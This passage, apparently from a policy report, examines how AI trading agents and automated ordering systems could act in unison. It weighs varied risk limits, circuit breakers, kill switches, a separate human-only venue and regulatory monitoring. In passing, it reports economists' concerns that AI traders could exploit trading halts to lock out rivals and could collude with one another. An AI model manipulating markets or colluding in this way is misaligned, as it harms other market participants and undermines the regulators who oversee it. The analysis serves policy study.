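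The best remedy also depended on the type of risk limit. When every adviser had a volatility limit, varying the limits cut the worst falls by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. When every adviser had a loss limit, slower trading cut them by 34%, and varying the limits had no clear effect. Kohli's simpler theory suggested the opposite. Slower trading helps less with volatility limits because it doesn't prevent rises in volatility that come from the news. Varying loss limits helps less because clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach a 15% loss at different times.

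Varied limits worked partly because of how the model was set up. In its main version, all the volatility limits begin to bind at roughly the same market volatility, about 20% a year, so almost any variation would have helped. Real platforms may already differ more. The model also leaves out traders who would anticipate the advisers' sales and could either steady the market or sell first.

In this model, AI advisers are dangerous in fast crashes. In a replay of the 2020 crash with advisers managing 10% of the market, prices fell 8.6 percentage points further, or 2.5 points further with the three remedies combined. In a replay of the slower 2008 crisis, the low point was 1.5 points less deep, because the advisers sold early and were buying again before the bottom.

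### Trading halts and kill switches

Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves past a set limit. Cecchetti and colleagues expect authorities will need to apply them more broadly and more often as AI spreads, probably with the help of AI. They also cite research showing that volatility rises sharply as a price nears the limit, because traders hurry to finish before trading stops. A strict rule in one country could also push trading into another.

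In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier agrees that trading halts have been useful because they give people time to work out what is happening. But he warns that AI traders could learn to exploit them. An AI trader might push a price to its limit to lock out rivals, or build up a position to profit when the market reopens.

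A kill switch would go further and turn AI traders off. Brunnermeier calls this partly an illusion. Automated traders supply most of the market's liquidity, so turning them off would remove the buyers that a falling market needs. It would also interrupt trades halfway. Suppose a bank has bought $100 million of bonds and its software is about to sell futures to protect against a fall in bond prices. If the switch is triggered between the two trades, the bank is left with an unprotected position it never intended to hold.

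The same problem would arise if an authority stopped automated ordering in a supply chain. Suppose the twenty fan retailers can't order for a week. When ordering resumes, each retailer orders for two weeks at once, so the factory's orders go from zero to 4,000. Because the lead time is four weeks, the retailers don't see the gap in deliveries until about a month after the halt. A missing delivery of fans is a nuisance, but if it were hospital medicines, patients could die. An order cap is safer because essential goods keep moving, and an authority could exempt hospitals from it.

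### A separate market for people

Brunnermeier proposes instead to divide the market in advance into two venues. One would handle fast trading dominated by AI, and a slower one would take simple orders and exclude AI traders. If the fast venue failed, regulators could switch it off and let essential trading move to the slow one. He compares the division to a ship's watertight compartments.

His argument rests on what he calls asymmetric understanding, meaning that AI agents can predict how people will act but people can't predict what the agents will do. People who don't know why a price is falling are reluctant to buy, so they do less to stop the fall. A separate venue would also keep human traders in practice, which matters if Meng and Chen are right that lost skills slow a market's recovery.

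The drawback of dividing a market is that each part has fewer buyers and sellers. Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible* quotes Brunnermeier as accepting that the slow venue might see little activity in normal times. That could defeat its purpose. If the venue usually handled 2% of trading and a crisis sent it another 18%, it would receive ten times its normal orders, and its traders would have had little recent practice. The venue would also need a way to tell whether people had copied their orders from a chatbot.

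Brunnermeier also suggests requiring human approval for large trades, but notes that people who approve too many trades stop reading them, and that someone who can't understand a trade approves it blindly. To stop AI traders from coordinating, he suggests requiring varied designs and holding frequent auctions in which all orders execute together, so that programs find it harder to detect and punish a rival that stops coordinating. Auctions would do little about a shared mistake, because every fund could still submit the same wrong order.

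In *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, a reply given at the same meeting, the economist Raghuram Rajan asks whether correlated behaviour may be the greatest danger of AI, and points to portfolio insurance in 1987. He also asks whether AI might buy when people panic. To show that models differ, he had three chatbots rewrite "Mary had a little lamb", and got three different verses. This is weak evidence about trading, since models can differ in style and still agree that a share is overpriced. Rajan notes that regulators already limit opaque or powerful traders through collateral, capital and leverage rules, and he wants more experience and debate before they change policy.

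One advantage of collateral and leverage rules is that, like order smoothing, they work whatever causes firms to act together. In the insurance simulation, the amount of spare capital mattered more than the number of risk models.

### What financial regulators can see

Financial authorities know more about how many firms use AI than about whether those firms act alike. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 responses, from one international organisation and authorities in 19 jurisdictions.

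Most of the authorities collected data on AI use, usually through voluntary surveys, but only a few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. The authorities also had no common definition of AI. The Financial Stability Board says this monitoring is at an early stage.

Cecchetti and colleagues think that existing tools are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them, for example by requiring banks to hold more capital and more readily available cash. They also suggest making AI providers bear some of the losses their systems cause. But financial authorities in the European Union can set rules only for the banks and funds that use the models, not for the providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based elsewhere.

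The Bank of England has come closest to testing the problem directly. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, said in the speech *Agents of change* that the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of AI agents cause herding, but she gave no results. She said the work could explore market-wide kill switches and building public goals into the agents' objectives. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

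The Bank's warnings became more specific in November. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

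Regulators could measure joint trading without seeing any client's records. In Kohli's proposal, each platform adds up its clients' trades, and an encrypted procedure then combines the platforms' totals, with a little random noise to protect individuals. In the simulations, a trading cap based on these totals worked as well as one based on exact data with 10 million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on many ordinary days.

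### Who could watch supply chains

No body like the Financial Policy Committee watches for correlated ordering of ordinary goods. National statistics offices publish figures on orders and stocks, but usually weeks later and without showing which software the firms used. Governments have sometimes asked firms for more data during a shortage. In 2021, when the chip shortage was already well under way, the US Commerce Department surveyed chip makers and their customers. It found that the median customer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five.

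A large supplier can see its own customers' orders, but not whether they are sending the same orders to its rivals. Software vendors can see more, because they hold many customers' sales data and planned orders before any supplier receives the orders. In the opening example, a vendor serving all twenty retailers could have seen that sales had risen by 10% and planned orders by 60%. It could also have varied its default settings so that the retailers did not all respond at once. But each retailer pays the vendor to keep its own shelves full, not to keep the factory's orders steady.

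### What competitors may share

Competition law limits how far firms can solve the problem together. A retailer can usually share its sales figures with its supplier, but sharing them with rival retailers is riskier because firms that know one another's plans can restrict supply and raise prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat exchanges of future prices and sales plans as among the most serious cases.

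American antitrust authorities once offered some protection for surveys run by a third party. The data had to be more than three months old and come from at least five firms, none of which could account for more than a quarter of any figure. The Justice Department withdrew that guidance in 2023. Its proposed 2025 settlement with RealPage would let the company train its software on landlords' private data only if the data were at least a year old.

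Old data are safer to share because firms can learn little from them about what a rival will do next, but for the same reason old data are useless for stopping a surge in orders this week. A public body or neutral third party could collect current figures and publish only the total, much as Kohli proposes for trading. If there are only a few firms, even a total can help them coordinate.

An agreement among rivals to stagger or cap their orders could also attract scrutiny, since it limits what they buy. A supplier that sets the same cap for each customer separately runs less risk, because the customers haven't made an agreement with one another.
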